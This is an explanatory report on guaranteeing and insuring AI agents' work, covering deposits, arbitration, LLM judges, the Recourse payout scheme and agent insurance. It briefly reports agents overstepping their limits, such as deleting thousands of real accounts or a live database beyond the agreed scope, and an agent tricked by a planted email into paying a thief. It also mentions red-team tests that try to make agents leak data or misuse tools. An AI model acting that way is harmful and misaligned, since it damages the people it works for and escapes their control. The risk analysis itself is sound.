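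A shared reserve can also run short when the provider is honest. If a faulty update makes the agent break its promise to 20 customers at once, a reserve that covers one payout leaves 19 unpaid. ERC-8210, a draft standard for guaranteeing agents' work, locks separate money for each job when the job begins, so one claim can't use up the money for another. For 20 open jobs with $10,000 payouts, this means locking $200,000, which costs $10,000 a year at 5 per cent interest, compared with $500 for a reserve that covers one payout. An insurer could post the deposits for a fee, but it would need to judge how likely each provider is to fail.

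## Settling disputes over what an agent did

A deposit pays the purchasing firm only after someone establishes that the supplier broke its promise. Suppose the firm says 40 chairs never arrived and the supplier says they did. The two can negotiate, perhaps agreeing on a partial refund. They can try mediation, in which a third party helps them reach an agreement but can't impose one. (This is mediation in the everyday sense, not the kind in which a mediator makes agents' moves for them.) Or they can go to arbitration, in which a third party makes a decision that binds both sides.

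A contract can combine arbitration with negotiation or mediation. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties can pause an arbitration for up to 30 days to negotiate or try mediation. For high-value deals, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises naming the arbitrator, the standard of evidence and any cancellation period in advance. Once a dispute starts, each side will want an arbitrator who seems likely to favour it.

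### From complaint to payment

A claim over the missing chairs would go through seven steps:

1. The firm notifies the supplier and whoever holds the deposit, before an agreed deadline.
2. Both sides hand over their evidence, such as the order, the carrier's delivery record and the execution traces.
3. The supplier gets a chance to repair the damage, here by sending the chairs.
4. The firm calculates what it has still lost. If 30 chairs turn up late, that might be the price of ten chairs plus an agreed sum for the delay.
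5. The supplier, and in some schemes anyone else, can challenge the claim for a fixed period.
6. If someone does, an arbitrator or a program decides. If nobody does, the claim stands.
7. The holder pays the firm from the deposit.

Proposals differ on who may file a dispute. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) lets agents file disputes themselves. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) lets an agent only flag a problem and leaves the filing to its principal, who is the party to the contract. Stone's approach seems safer, since a faulty agent could otherwise file thousands of claims in an afternoon.

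Stone would give the buyer 72 hours to dispute a deal of up to $1,000 and 14 days to dispute a larger one. If the buyer stays silent, the seller gets the money. Filing costs 10 per cent of the deal's value, up to $1,000, and the winner gets the fee back. If the arbitrators miss their deadline, the buyer gets a refund according to one table in the draft, but the text recommends holding the money and appointing new arbitrators. The second rule is better, because under the first a buyer could win by overloading the arbitrators with other cases.

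Stone also separates disputes that a program can settle, such as whether an agent exceeded its mandate, from those that need judgement, such as whether the chairs are good enough. A signed trace can prove what an agent ordered, but not that its principal wanted it. Both proposals are only drafts submitted to the IETF, and Kotecha's expired in April 2026. Stone's own company, SwarmSync, would choose the arbitrators.

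### Recourse, a scheme for damage that a formula can measure

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed Recourse, a set of smart contracts that pays for damage done by an agent that had permission to act. It divides actions into three classes:

- Reversible actions are those that software can reliably undo, such as a change to a file with a saved history. They need no claim.
- Compensable actions can do damage that has a limit, that agreed records can measure and that a deposit can cover. An example is deleting too many rows from a database that has a recent backup.
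- Excluded actions can do damage that nobody can reliably repair or put a limit on in advance. They include leaking private data, sending money irreversibly and anything with physical effects. Recourse leaves these to human approval or an outright block.

Most of the purchasing firm's losses would therefore fall outside the scheme, since they come from payments it can't reverse and chairs that don't arrive. Recourse suits work in which agents alter databases, code and cloud services.

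The agent's provider first registers a contract for one type of action on one named resource. The contract sets out the permitted scope, the repair tool, the losses covered, a formula for the payout, the evidence required and the deadlines. Recourse admits an action only if its effects can't spread beyond that scope, the repair tool is ready to use and the formula gives an amount for every possible outcome. The deposit must also cover the action's largest possible payout plus all those still open.

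If an admitted action goes wrong, Recourse applies these tests to the claim:

| Test | If the claim fails it |
|---|---|
| Did the action stay within the agreed scope? | Out of the scheme |
| Is the remaining loss of a kind and size that the contract covers? | Out of the scheme |
| Is the case free of excluded harm, such as leaked data? | Out of the scheme |
| Is the evidence of the required grade? | Arbitration |
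| Did the repair tool run properly and report in time? | Arbitration |
| Can the formula give an amount from the records alone? | Arbitration |
| Does the deposit cover that amount? | Arbitration |

If a claim passes every test, the smart contract pays automatically unless somebody challenges the claim in time. Much depends on the evidence, which Recourse sorts into four grades by who can vouch for it.

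| Grade | Who vouches for the record | Where the claim goes |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Anyone, by replaying the action against public data | Automatic settlement |
| L1 | The company hosting the database or service, which signs the record | Automatic settlement |
| L2 | Software run by the agent's own provider | Arbitration |
| L3 | The injured party, in its own words | Review under a default rule in the contract |

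### A deletion that went too far

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe an agent that deletes too much from a Postgres database, under a contract with a $1,000 maximum payout and a $10,000 deposit. The other figures here are invented. A customer asks the agent to remove 500 test accounts from one section of its database. The agent removes those and 5,000 real ones. The contract pays 20 cents for each real account that stays lost and $10 for each minute the database is down.

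The provider's software records the deletion, along with fingerprints of that section of the database before and after, and the host signs the record. The repair tool then restores the latest backup. This brings back 4,000 of the real accounts, but customers opened the other 1,000 after the backup was made. The database is down for 40 minutes. The payout is

1,000 × $0.20 + 40 × $10 = $600.

The customer files a claim for $600 and posts a bond. If nobody challenges it, the contract pays.

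Repair comes first so that the payout covers only what is still missing. If the contract had paid immediately for all 5,000 accounts, the customer would have received the full $1,000 and then got most of the accounts back. The repair also produces a record of the remaining loss that others can check, whereas an estimate made in the first hour would be mostly a guess.

The claim would be handled differently if the facts changed slightly. If the host hadn't signed the record, the evidence would be only L2 and an arbitrator would have to decide. An arbitrator would also have to decide if the backup had been out of date. If the agent had also emailed the accounts to a stranger, the claim would fall outside the scheme.

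The scheme would also not cover an agent that deleted a different section of the database, even though the customer would be harmed just as much. PocketOS would have had this problem, since a contract covering only its test environment would have paid nothing for the live database. Recourse therefore still needs a filter that keeps the agent within the agreed scope.

### How much harm Recourse covered

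Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse on simulated Postgres actions into which they had inserted faults. They compared it with a system that checked permissions and repaired what it could but paid nothing. Recourse cut the harm left uncompensated by 49.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.6 points either way. One set of runs shows where such a cut comes from, in arbitrary units of harm:

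| | Permission checks and repair | Recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | 6,796 | 5,464 |
| Repaired | 1,796 | 1,796 |
| Paid for | 0 | 1,198 |
| Left uncompensated | 5,000 | 2,470 |

Payouts account for less than half of the improvement. The rest, 1,332 units, is harm that Recourse prevented by rejecting some of the actions. Some rejected actions might have been useful, and the table doesn't include their value.

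An ordinary escrow run by one central platform did exactly as well as the public ledger system. This was bound to happen because the researchers gave both the same payout formula, limits and faults. The argument for a public ledger is that a platform could refuse to pay, block a complaint or lose the records. A firm that already trusts a marketplace with its payments has little to gain from the more complicated system.

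The researchers also ran the software on a real Postgres database, a code repository and a stand-in for Amazon's cloud, all on one machine. Every record it produced was grade L2, which Recourse sends to arbitration, so the automatic route still needs to be tested with records signed by an independent host.

Ledger fees could be a problem for small claims, though probably a smaller one than Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest. They put the fees for an undisputed claim at $278, more than a quarter of the maximum payout, but they assume a fee rate about 4,500 times the one they measured on a test network. At the measured rate, the fees would be about 6 cents.

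### When an outsider will challenge a false claim

Automatic settlement is safe only if somebody challenges false claims. Recourse lets outsiders do this for profit. The claimant posts a bond of *b* dollars, and a challenger posts *γb*, where *γ* is the size of its bond relative to the claimant's. Whoever is right takes the other's bond. If checking the claim costs *c* and the challenge has a chance *p* of succeeding, the challenger expects to gain

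*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *γb* − *c*.

This is positive when

*p* > (*γ* + *c*/*b*) / (1 + *γ*).

If both bonds are $500 and checking costs $50, the threshold is (1 + 0.1) / 2, so the outsider must be more than 55 per cent sure that the claim is false. If both bonds are $50, the threshold rises to (1 + 1) / 2, or 100 per cent. A challenger who was certain to win would then only recover the cost of checking, so outsiders have no reason to check small claims.

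Making the challenger's bond smaller lowers how sure the challenger must be for a challenge to be worthwhile. If the claimant posts $500 and the challenger only $100, the challenger needs to be just 25 per cent sure. But a smaller bond also makes it easier to harass honest claimants, who have to wait for their money while an arbitrator deals with each challenge.

An outsider also has to pay for a check before learning whether a claim is false. Suppose a check costs $50 and always reveals the truth, and exposing a false claim earns $500. Checking every claim is then profitable only if more than one in ten is false. If checks deter so many false claims that the rate falls below this, outsiders will stop checking because they would lose money, and cheating becomes safe again.

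The agent's provider has a stronger motive than any outsider to challenge a false claim, because the payout comes from its deposit. With a $600 claim and $50 bonds, a provider gains by challenging if it is more than about 14 per cent sure the claim is false. Outsiders therefore matter most when the provider has shut down, isn't watching or has deposited somebody else's money.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulation, losses were about five times higher when claimants inflated their claims and nobody challenged them. When half of the challengers colluded, Recourse wrongly rejected 58 per cent of claims. These are deliberately bad cases, and real challengers may behave differently.

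### Choosing who decides

| Decider | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace staff | Already hold the order records and the money | The marketplace may favour its better customers |
| Arbitration body | Courts know how to enforce its decisions | Fees too high for small claims |
| Paid online jurors | Neither side employs them | They earn money by agreeing with one another |
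| Language model | Fast, and cheap enough for small claims | The result depends on the model and its version |

Marketplace staff could settle the chair dispute in a day by phoning the carrier. But a marketplace that earns a commission from suppliers might hesitate to rule against a large one. It might also favour the purchasing firm, which spends $10 million a year, over a small supplier.

Arbitration bodies have begun to use AI to make arbitration cheaper. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the first such service from a major institution. Under the rules of February 2026, the claimant pays $2,500. The two sides submit their arguments and documents online and correct the AI's summaries of them. The AI then drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing.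 This takes about nine weeks, plus the time for correcting the summaries, if both sides use all the time they are allowed and nobody files a counterclaim. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*, the association itself forecasts that the tool will save at least 20 to 25 per cent of the time and 35 per cent of the cost in suitable construction cases.

Kleros is the best-known system of paid online jurors. Prospective jurors stake its cryptocurrency, and those who stake more are more likely to be chosen. According to Oxford Law Blogs, jurors who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose part of their stake. This is meant to encourage each juror to vote for the answer that other careful jurors would give. But a juror who notices something the others missed loses money by voting accordingly. A wealthy party could also try to control the jury by staking a large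 amount. If a supplier secretly held 30 per cent of the staked currency, it would control at least two of three jurors about 22 per cent of the time, assuming jurors are drawn independently in proportion to stake.

### How language models judge

Language models are by far the fastest way to settle a dispute. GenLayer, a company that sells AI dispute resolution, escalates hard cases to up to 1,500 AI validators and promises a verdict in minutes, according to Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents*. In July 2026, GenLayer and 26 other companies launched Internet Court, a proposed standard for disputes between agents, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026).

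Tests of older models as judges gave mixed results. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, while sympathy influenced the judges. But *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found significant bias in 14 of 15 models, in some cases from details such as a party's sexual orientation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4 per cent of questions correctly in the knowledge part of a Polish exam for procurement judges, but scored only 37 out of 100 for a written judgment. Current models are far more capable and would probably score higher.

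A more recent experiment shows that better models can still disagree with one another. Ast, George and Dean, all of Kleros, took 99 real customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, that Kleros jurors had already decided. They gave language models the same files and rules. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports that ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human result. The next version, Opus 4.8, decided 11 cases differently from Opus 4.7, 10 of them in the company's favour.

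In one of these cases, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022. Lemon had no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated the charge as probable fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak but decided that the customer hadn't proved the case. Lawyers could argue for either answer, and the experiment had no independent list of correct answers. The experiment shows that whoever chooses the model can tilt the results, and that an update can change them without anyone's agreement. A contract that relies on an AI arbitrator should therefore name the exact version and say what happens when its maker retires it.

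Ast and his colleagues suggest using a panel of several models so that their biases cancel out. This works only if the models make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers and found that adding copies of the same model barely improved accuracy. Different models can also share a bias. ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 each sided with Lemon in at least 94 of the 99 cases, so a panel of the two would have sided with Lemon about as often.

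That study also found that swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict 32 per cent of the time with a small model and 12 to 15 per cent with stronger ones. A marketplace could have a model judge each dispute twice, once with the buyer's case first and once with the seller's, and send it to a person if the verdicts differ.

Limiting the amount at stake is another safeguard. Stone's draft gives AI panels disputes of up to $1,000 and human arbitrators the rest, so the purchasing firm's $10,000 orders would go to humans. *Agent Legal Context*, an early draft standard, similarly allows automatic decisions only below a published threshold and requires a route to a human process when they fail. Posner would also keep humans for close calls, whatever the amount, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

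### Whether a court will enforce the decision

A smart contract that holds enough money can carry out a decision without a court. The winner still needs a court to recover any loss above the deposit, and the loser needs one to undo a bad decision.

Enforcement should still be possible when agents made the deal, since the parties to the case are the companies behind them. It may be harder to prove that the companies agreed to arbitrate, because two agents can finish a deal without leaving a shared record of its terms. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a standard, launched in June 2026, that attaches a fingerprint of the terms to the payment. Those terms can include the governing law and the method for settling disputes. Each side keeps a copy of the terms and can later prove which version applied, but the standard doesn't make them enforceable.

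Decisions by human arbitrators have strong legal backing. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, requires courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards with few exceptions. *Legal Context Protocol* says this makes the American Arbitration Association's awards enforceable in over 170 countries.

The position is less clear when AI has done some of the work. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an award in a dispute over 1,225,000 Canadian dollars because every legal source it cited was fictitious. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported case of its kind. The arbitrator said he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool for supporting sources and didn't check them. The court accepted that arbitrators may use AI for help but ruled that it must not drive the decision.

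A model deciding alone would face a bigger obstacle in some countries. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, as Mayer Brown notes, and Dutch law also requires a human, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* between three specialists. The convention doesn't expressly require a human arbitrator. All three specialists thought the parties' consent could remove many objections to an AI decision but not all, and they set different limits. Nappert, an arbitrator, argued that consent can't override objections based on public policy. Ast thought courts should respect informed consent and keep the public-policy objection for parties who couldn't understand what they were accepting. Ortolani, a law professor, pointed out that the EU's AI Act may forbid leaving the whole decision to a machine, and left open whether a court could then refuse to enforce the decision.

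US courts have yet to settle whether an arbitral award can be challenged over the use of AI. One court dismissed such a challenge for lack of jurisdiction without considering the argument, according to A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration*. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?* found no court decision on any award from the American Arbitration Association's AI pilot.

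Online jurors have had one success, with a human arbitrator's help. In 2020 a Mexican landlord began an arbitration under a contract that required the arbitrator to refer the dispute to Kleros. Three jurors decided it in 20 days, and the arbitrator wrote their decision into a signed award four days later, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* recounts. A Mexican court enforced the award in May 2021. The same blog's *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention* objects that the arbitrator adopted the jurors' decision without meaningful scrutiny, and recommends that arbitrators check such decisions for fairness first. The same approach could work for a model's decision if the arbitrator actually examines it.

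### What a claim is worth to the purchasing firm

A bad order costs the firm $8,000. If arbitration carries a $2,500 fee that the firm can't recover, it is worthwhile if the chance of winning and collecting the money is above 31 per cent. Under Stone's rules, the firm would pay $1,000 and get it back unless it lost the case, so a chance above 11 per cent would be enough.

With a good filter and reviewer, about 2.8 bad orders a year still get through. If the firm took all of them to the American Arbitration Association and won and collected in 80 per cent of cases, it would recover about $17,900 a year and pay $7,000 in fees. If its suppliers had posted no deposits and it could collect in only 30 per cent of cases, it would recover about $6,700, less than the fees.

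## Insuring what agents do

Even with a good filter and an attentive reviewer, about 2.8 of the purchasing firm's orders go wrong each year, costing $22,400. Arbitration recovers money only if the firm can find the supplier and the supplier can pay. An insurer would also pay when the supplier has vanished, but the firm would owe a premium even in years when no orders go wrong.

### From application to payment

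Before offering a policy, the insurer assesses the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how open-ended its work is and how closely people supervise it. The paper also suggests asking who manages the risk and whether that person can explain the agent's main safeguards.

One such safeguard is the "rule of two". An agent should be able to do at most two of three risky things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and send messages outside the firm or make important changes inside it. The firm's purchasing agent does all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, sees the firm's accounts and pays invoices, so an insurer would probably insist on an action firewall.

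Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and a correct answer may be out of date within months. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agent regularly. Running it on its normal work shows how often it fails, and attacking it shows how much damage a failure could do. If several agents work together, the tester can also corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others catch the error or pass it on.

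The insurer then sets the terms. The firm's policy might look like this:

| Term | What it settles | The firm's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events the insurer pays for | A paid order that never arrives or turns out to be useless |
| Deductible | How much of each loss the firm bears | The first $2,000 |
| Limit | The most the insurer will pay | $100,000 a year |
| Exclusions | Which losses the insurer won't cover | Payments that went around the firm's filter |
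| Aggregation clause | Whether related losses count as one | Each bad order is a separate loss |

The last term can change a payout a lot. Suppose one fault spoils six orders. If they count as six losses, the firm bears $2,000 of each and the insurer pays $36,000. If they count as one, the firm bears $2,000 in total and the insurer pays $46,000. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts covering agents should specify what makes losses related, such as errors from the same faulty dataset.

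Their pricing formula is roughly

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the average payout, probability is the chance of a loss each time the agent acts, and exposure is how much the agent does. The adjustments reflect the agent's design, the industry and the risk of many losses at once. For the firm, the first three terms give $6,000 × 0.0028 × 1,000 orders, or $16,800 a year.

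The probability is the hardest part to estimate. Insurers normally work it out from past claims, but agents change too fast for these to be a good guide. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where the paper's lead author works, estimates that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, while use grew by about 350 per cent a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80 per cent in two years. The largest losses seem to have grown over the same period, so an insurer relying on old figures might charge too much for small errors and too little for disasters. According to the paper, the incident data are too noisy for firm conclusions.

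Once the policy starts, the insurer has to notice changes in the agent. The company that supplies the model could report which version a customer is using, whether the safety filters are on and how often the agent makes payments. This would be much cheaper than sending auditors, but it would give the insurer a detailed view of the customer's business.

After a loss, the insurer may first send specialists to stop the agent and restore an earlier version. It then compares the execution trace with the policy, pays the loss minus the deductible, and usually takes over the firm's right to seek compensation from the supplier. Exclusions are likely to cause disputes. If a policy excludes faults in the underlying model, someone has to determine whether the model or the firm's own software caused the loss. One way to test this is to run the same prompts on the model without the firm's software. Since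 a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the test may show only which cause is more likely.

An insurance policy doesn't guarantee full compensation. Cyber insurance covers hacking and data breaches, but in the average breach it pays for 28 per cent of an insured business's losses, according to a figure Trout and colleagues cite.

### What the firm gets for its premium

An insurer's premiums also have to pay for staff, sales, reserves and profit. If claims are 60 per cent of premiums, the firm's premium is

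$16,800 / 0.6 = $28,000.

That is more than the $22,400 the firm expects to lose without insurance. With insurance, it would also pay an average of $5,600 a year in deductibles, which raises its expected cost to $33,600. The extra $11,200 mainly buys protection against a bad year. The table shows some possible years, assuming that bad orders have separate causes.

| Bad orders in the year | Chance | Cost without insurance | Cost with insurance |
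|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | $0 | $28,000 |
| 3 | 22% | $24,000 | $34,000 |
| 5 | 9% | $40,000 | $38,000 |
| 7 | 2% | $56,000 | $42,000 |

The firm comes out ahead only with five or more bad orders, which happens in about 15 per cent of years. A firm that buys $10 million of goods a year can probably survive losing $56,000, so this protection is hardly worth $11,200. The policy might still make sense if the insurer's specialists are good in an emergency, or if a customer or lender insists on it.

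A policy that pays only for yearly losses above $50,000 would suit the firm better. Claims for bad orders with separate causes would then average about $240 a year, and the premium for them would be about $400. The insurer would add a charge for rarer and larger losses, such as an $800,000 loss from a faulty update, but those are the ones the firm can't easily absorb.

### One fault at 200 firms

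If the insurer sells the $28,000 policy to 200 similar firms, it collects $5.6 million and expects to pay $3.36 million in claims for 560 bad orders. If the bad orders have separate causes, firms with more of them than expected will largely be offset by firms with fewer, and total claims will be within about $280,000 of the expected amount in 19 years out of 20.

Now suppose that many suppliers' agents run on one model, and a faulty update spoils 30 per cent of the 20 orders that each firm has open. That adds 6 bad orders at each firm, or 1,200 in all, and the insurer owes

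1,200 × $6,000 = $7.2 million.

This is more than the year's premiums, even if there are no other claims. With the usual claims the total is $10.56 million, so the insurer would need about $5 million from other sources before paying any of its own costs.

Doubling the number of insured firms to 400 wouldn't help, because claims would double along with premiums. It would help to cover firms whose suppliers use different models. If the fault affected only a third as many orders, total claims would be $5.76 million, close to the premiums. But according to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply more than 80 per cent of the market for models that businesses build on. That limits how far an insurer can spread its risk.

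Such a fault occurred in 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it excessively agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later. Many companies keep a second provider's model ready for outages, but this doesn't help when agents keep running and place bad orders that nobody has noticed yet. A court ruling that widens liability could also raise claims under many policies at once.

Charging for the average cost of a shared fault is easier than holding enough money to pay for one. A fault like this every 20 years would add $360,000 a year to expected claims, or $1,800 for each firm. The insurer would also need to keep the missing $5 million in reserve at all times. If that money cost 10 per cent a year, it would add another $2,500 a year for each firm.

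For now, insurers mostly respond by setting low limits and excluding faults at the large model providers. These terms keep the insurer solvent but leave the firm with the loss it most needs to insure. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for disasters costing up to about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, for which they think governments would have to provide most of the money.

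### What companies can buy in late 2026

Many companies may have some cover for harm done by AI agents without knowing it, because ordinary policies seldom mention AI and may not exclude such harm. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies like these. The insurers hadn't charged for the risk, which gives them a reason to contest claims.

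US insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to others. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard clauses to do so. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions of their own, and regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such filings. The standard definition includes any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, so it does not distinguish between a program that drafts emails and an agent that pays invoices.

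MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording, and most cyber insurers are clarifying how existing terms apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE's cyber policies, for example, cover an ordinary cyber incident, such as a data breach, even if AI caused it.

That may still leave out losses like PocketOS's, in which the agent used valid access. Some insurers are also discussing whether to exclude losses that a single model causes at many companies, and losses from expensive decisions by agents that worked as designed.

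Stand-alone policies are meant to fill these gaps. Munich Re, Armilla and AXA XL sell cover for specific problems, such as a model that performs worse than promised, produces false information or infringes copyright. In November, Cowbell launched a broader policy for small and medium-sized US businesses (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). It covers a business's own losses as well as claims from others, and its triggers include an AI tool exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or being manipulated.

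One of Cowbell's examples resembles the purchasing firm's business. An agent misreads which invoices are approved, pays some twice and pays for cancelled orders. One supplier then goes into liquidation, and the business can't recover all the money. The policy may also cover the usage charges an agent runs up when it gets stuck in a loop. Cowbell assesses applicants on how well they can observe their AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls apply to them.

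These triggers concern the buyer's own AI. If a planted email tricks the purchasing agent into paying a thief, the policy may pay. If the agent places a sensible order and the supplier ships nothing, the loss may fall outside the policy because the agent did nothing wrong. The firm should ask about both cases, since the $28,000 policy in the example covers both.

It should also ask who pays if the insurer fails. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which gives an insurer more freedom over prices and terms, but state guarantee funds generally don't pay the claims of a non-admitted insurer that goes bankrupt. A fault that hits many customers at once could bankrupt the insurer.

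Harbor, a San Francisco company, combines insurance with an action firewall. It plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This gives Harbor a strong reason to make its firewall work. But it started with $10 million in funding (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026), and the shared fault in the 200-firm example would use up $7.2 million of that.

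Little is public about the terms of stand-alone policies. Trout and colleagues report limits of up to $50 million and call the products expensive, scarce and often narrow. They cite a survey in which more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would be willing to pay at least 10 per cent more for cover against generative AI risks, but that is not a market price. Bacudo gives no premiums or limits for Cowbell's policy.

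There is even less evidence of paid claims. Claims Journal reports that insurers have relatively little claims data on losses caused by AI, and Cowbell's examples are scenarios it wrote to explain the policy. A buyer therefore can't yet compare what these insurers charge with what they pay out, or learn how often they refuse claims.

### The certificate behind ElevenLabs' policy

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced that it was the first company to have insurance for voice agents based on a certificate under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. The insurance covers mistakes such as giving a customer wrong information. To qualify, ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios modelled on real AI failures.

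The standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory, as explained by Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. Certification has four stages and usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. A review of the agent's powers and existing safeguards identifies any gaps.
2. The company closes them.
3. AIUC attacks the live system, trying to make it leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools.
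4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate.

A certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. This is better than a yearly questionnaire, but a provider could still change its model the day after a test.

ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't include a pass rate, so the number of tests alone doesn't show how reliable the agents are. Even if they passed every test, their true failure rate on similar tests could be as high as about 1 in 1,900, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a single category, with an average of 417 tests, it could be as high as 0.7 per cent. ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million agents. If each took one call a day and failed 1 time in 1,900, there would be about 1,500 failures a day. Ordinary calls are probably easier than deliberate attacks, so the real rate may be much lower, but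 attackers may find methods that the tests didn't include.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests, roles that an outsider might prefer to see separated. ElevenLabs also helps write the requirements for voice agents. An insurer that pays the claims would have reason to check that the tests predict losses, but ElevenLabs doesn't name the insurer or give the premium or coverage limit.

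Businesses that build agents on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75 per cent of the certification requirements met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified its agent in four weeks, and configuring the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. This head start makes certification affordable for smaller companies, but it also means many certified agents share the same safeguards, so one flaw could affect all of them. An insurer therefore shouldn't treat their certificates as independent evidence.

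### An insurer that posts the deposit

A deposit protects the purchasing firm only if the supplier can afford to lock up the money. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes that an insurer post the deposit instead. The agent's provider pays a premium and leaves a smaller sum with the insurer as a deductible. The insurer locks its own stake in a register linked to the agent's identity, where customers can check it before they deal with the agent.

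The provider also lets the insurer read the agent's private records, so the insurer can investigate a claim without making them public. Several specialist insurers could examine one agent, with one testing its resistance to manipulation and another its spending limits. A master insurer could then rely on their certificates when posting the final stake.

If the agent causes a loss, the user files a claim and posts a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can escalate the claim, and both sides post a further bond while a verifier decides. Hu and Chen present this as a design pattern with a mathematical model and leave practical tests to future work.

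In the model, *L* is the user's loss, *B* is each side's bond, *F* is the verifier's fee and *G* is what the agent gains by cheating. The insurer's stake is *S*ᵢ, the deductible is *S*ₐ and the agent's future business is worth *V*. Hu and Chen find that the agent behaves honestly and the insurer pays every valid claim if three conditions hold:

- 2*L* + *B* > *F*, so that users pursue valid claims
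- *S*ᵢ ≥ *L*, so that the insurer can pay
- *S*ₐ + *V* > *G*, so that cheating doesn't pay

The first condition contains a mistake. It comes from comparing a payoff of *L* + *B* − *F* for a user who wins with −*L* for one who gives up. The second figure includes the loss that the user has already suffered, but the first leaves it out. Including it in both gives the winner

−*L* + *L* + *B* − *F* = *B* − *F*,

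so escalating is worthwhile only if *L* + *B* > *F*. Take a loss of $8,000, a bond of $500 and a fee of $10,000. The published condition holds, because $16,500 is more than $10,000. But a firm that won would end up $9,500 out of pocket, compared with $8,000 if it had given up.

The fee is also handled inconsistently, since the written rules charge it only to the losing side but the formulas subtract it from the winner's payoff too. If only the loser pays, a user with a valid claim always gains by escalating, as long as the verifier never makes mistakes. The first condition is then unnecessary, and the main result still holds.

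The second condition covers only one loss. If a supplier's agent spoils six orders, an $8,000 stake pays for only one. The third is the usual deterrence condition for a deposit, and it doesn't include the insurer's stake. That stake compensates victims, but only the provider's own money and future business, including its ability to get insurance, discourage cheating. A supplier that gains $8,000 by stealing and has $4,000 of future business would still need a deductible of more than $4,000, however large the insurer's stake.

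The model also assumes a verifier that is always right. Suppose instead that the verifier upholds a share *q* of valid claims and that the loser pays the fee. Escalating a valid claim is then worthwhile if

*q* > (*B* + *F*) / (*L* + 2*B* + *F*).

With a loss of $8,000, a bond of $500 and a fee of $1,000, the threshold is 15 per cent. A dishonest user faces the same threshold, so false claims for $8,000 are profitable if the verifier upholds more than 15 per cent of them.

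The insurer's behaviour is more fragile. Leaving the deductible aside, it does better to pay a valid claim than to refuse it only if

*q* > (*L* + *B*) / (*L* + 2*B* + *F* + *R*),

where *R* is the damage to its reputation if the verifier overrules it. With *R* at zero, the threshold is 85 per cent. If the verifier upholds 80 per cent of valid claims, refusing an $8,000 claim costs the insurer $7,500 on average, so it gains by refusing every one. A reputation cost of $2,000 would lower the threshold to 71 per cent.

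Larger bonds help on both sides. At $2,000 each, the insurer's threshold falls to 77 per cent, and the threshold for a profitable false claim rises to 23 per cent. But some honest users won't have $2,000 to post.

### Adding insurance to escrow

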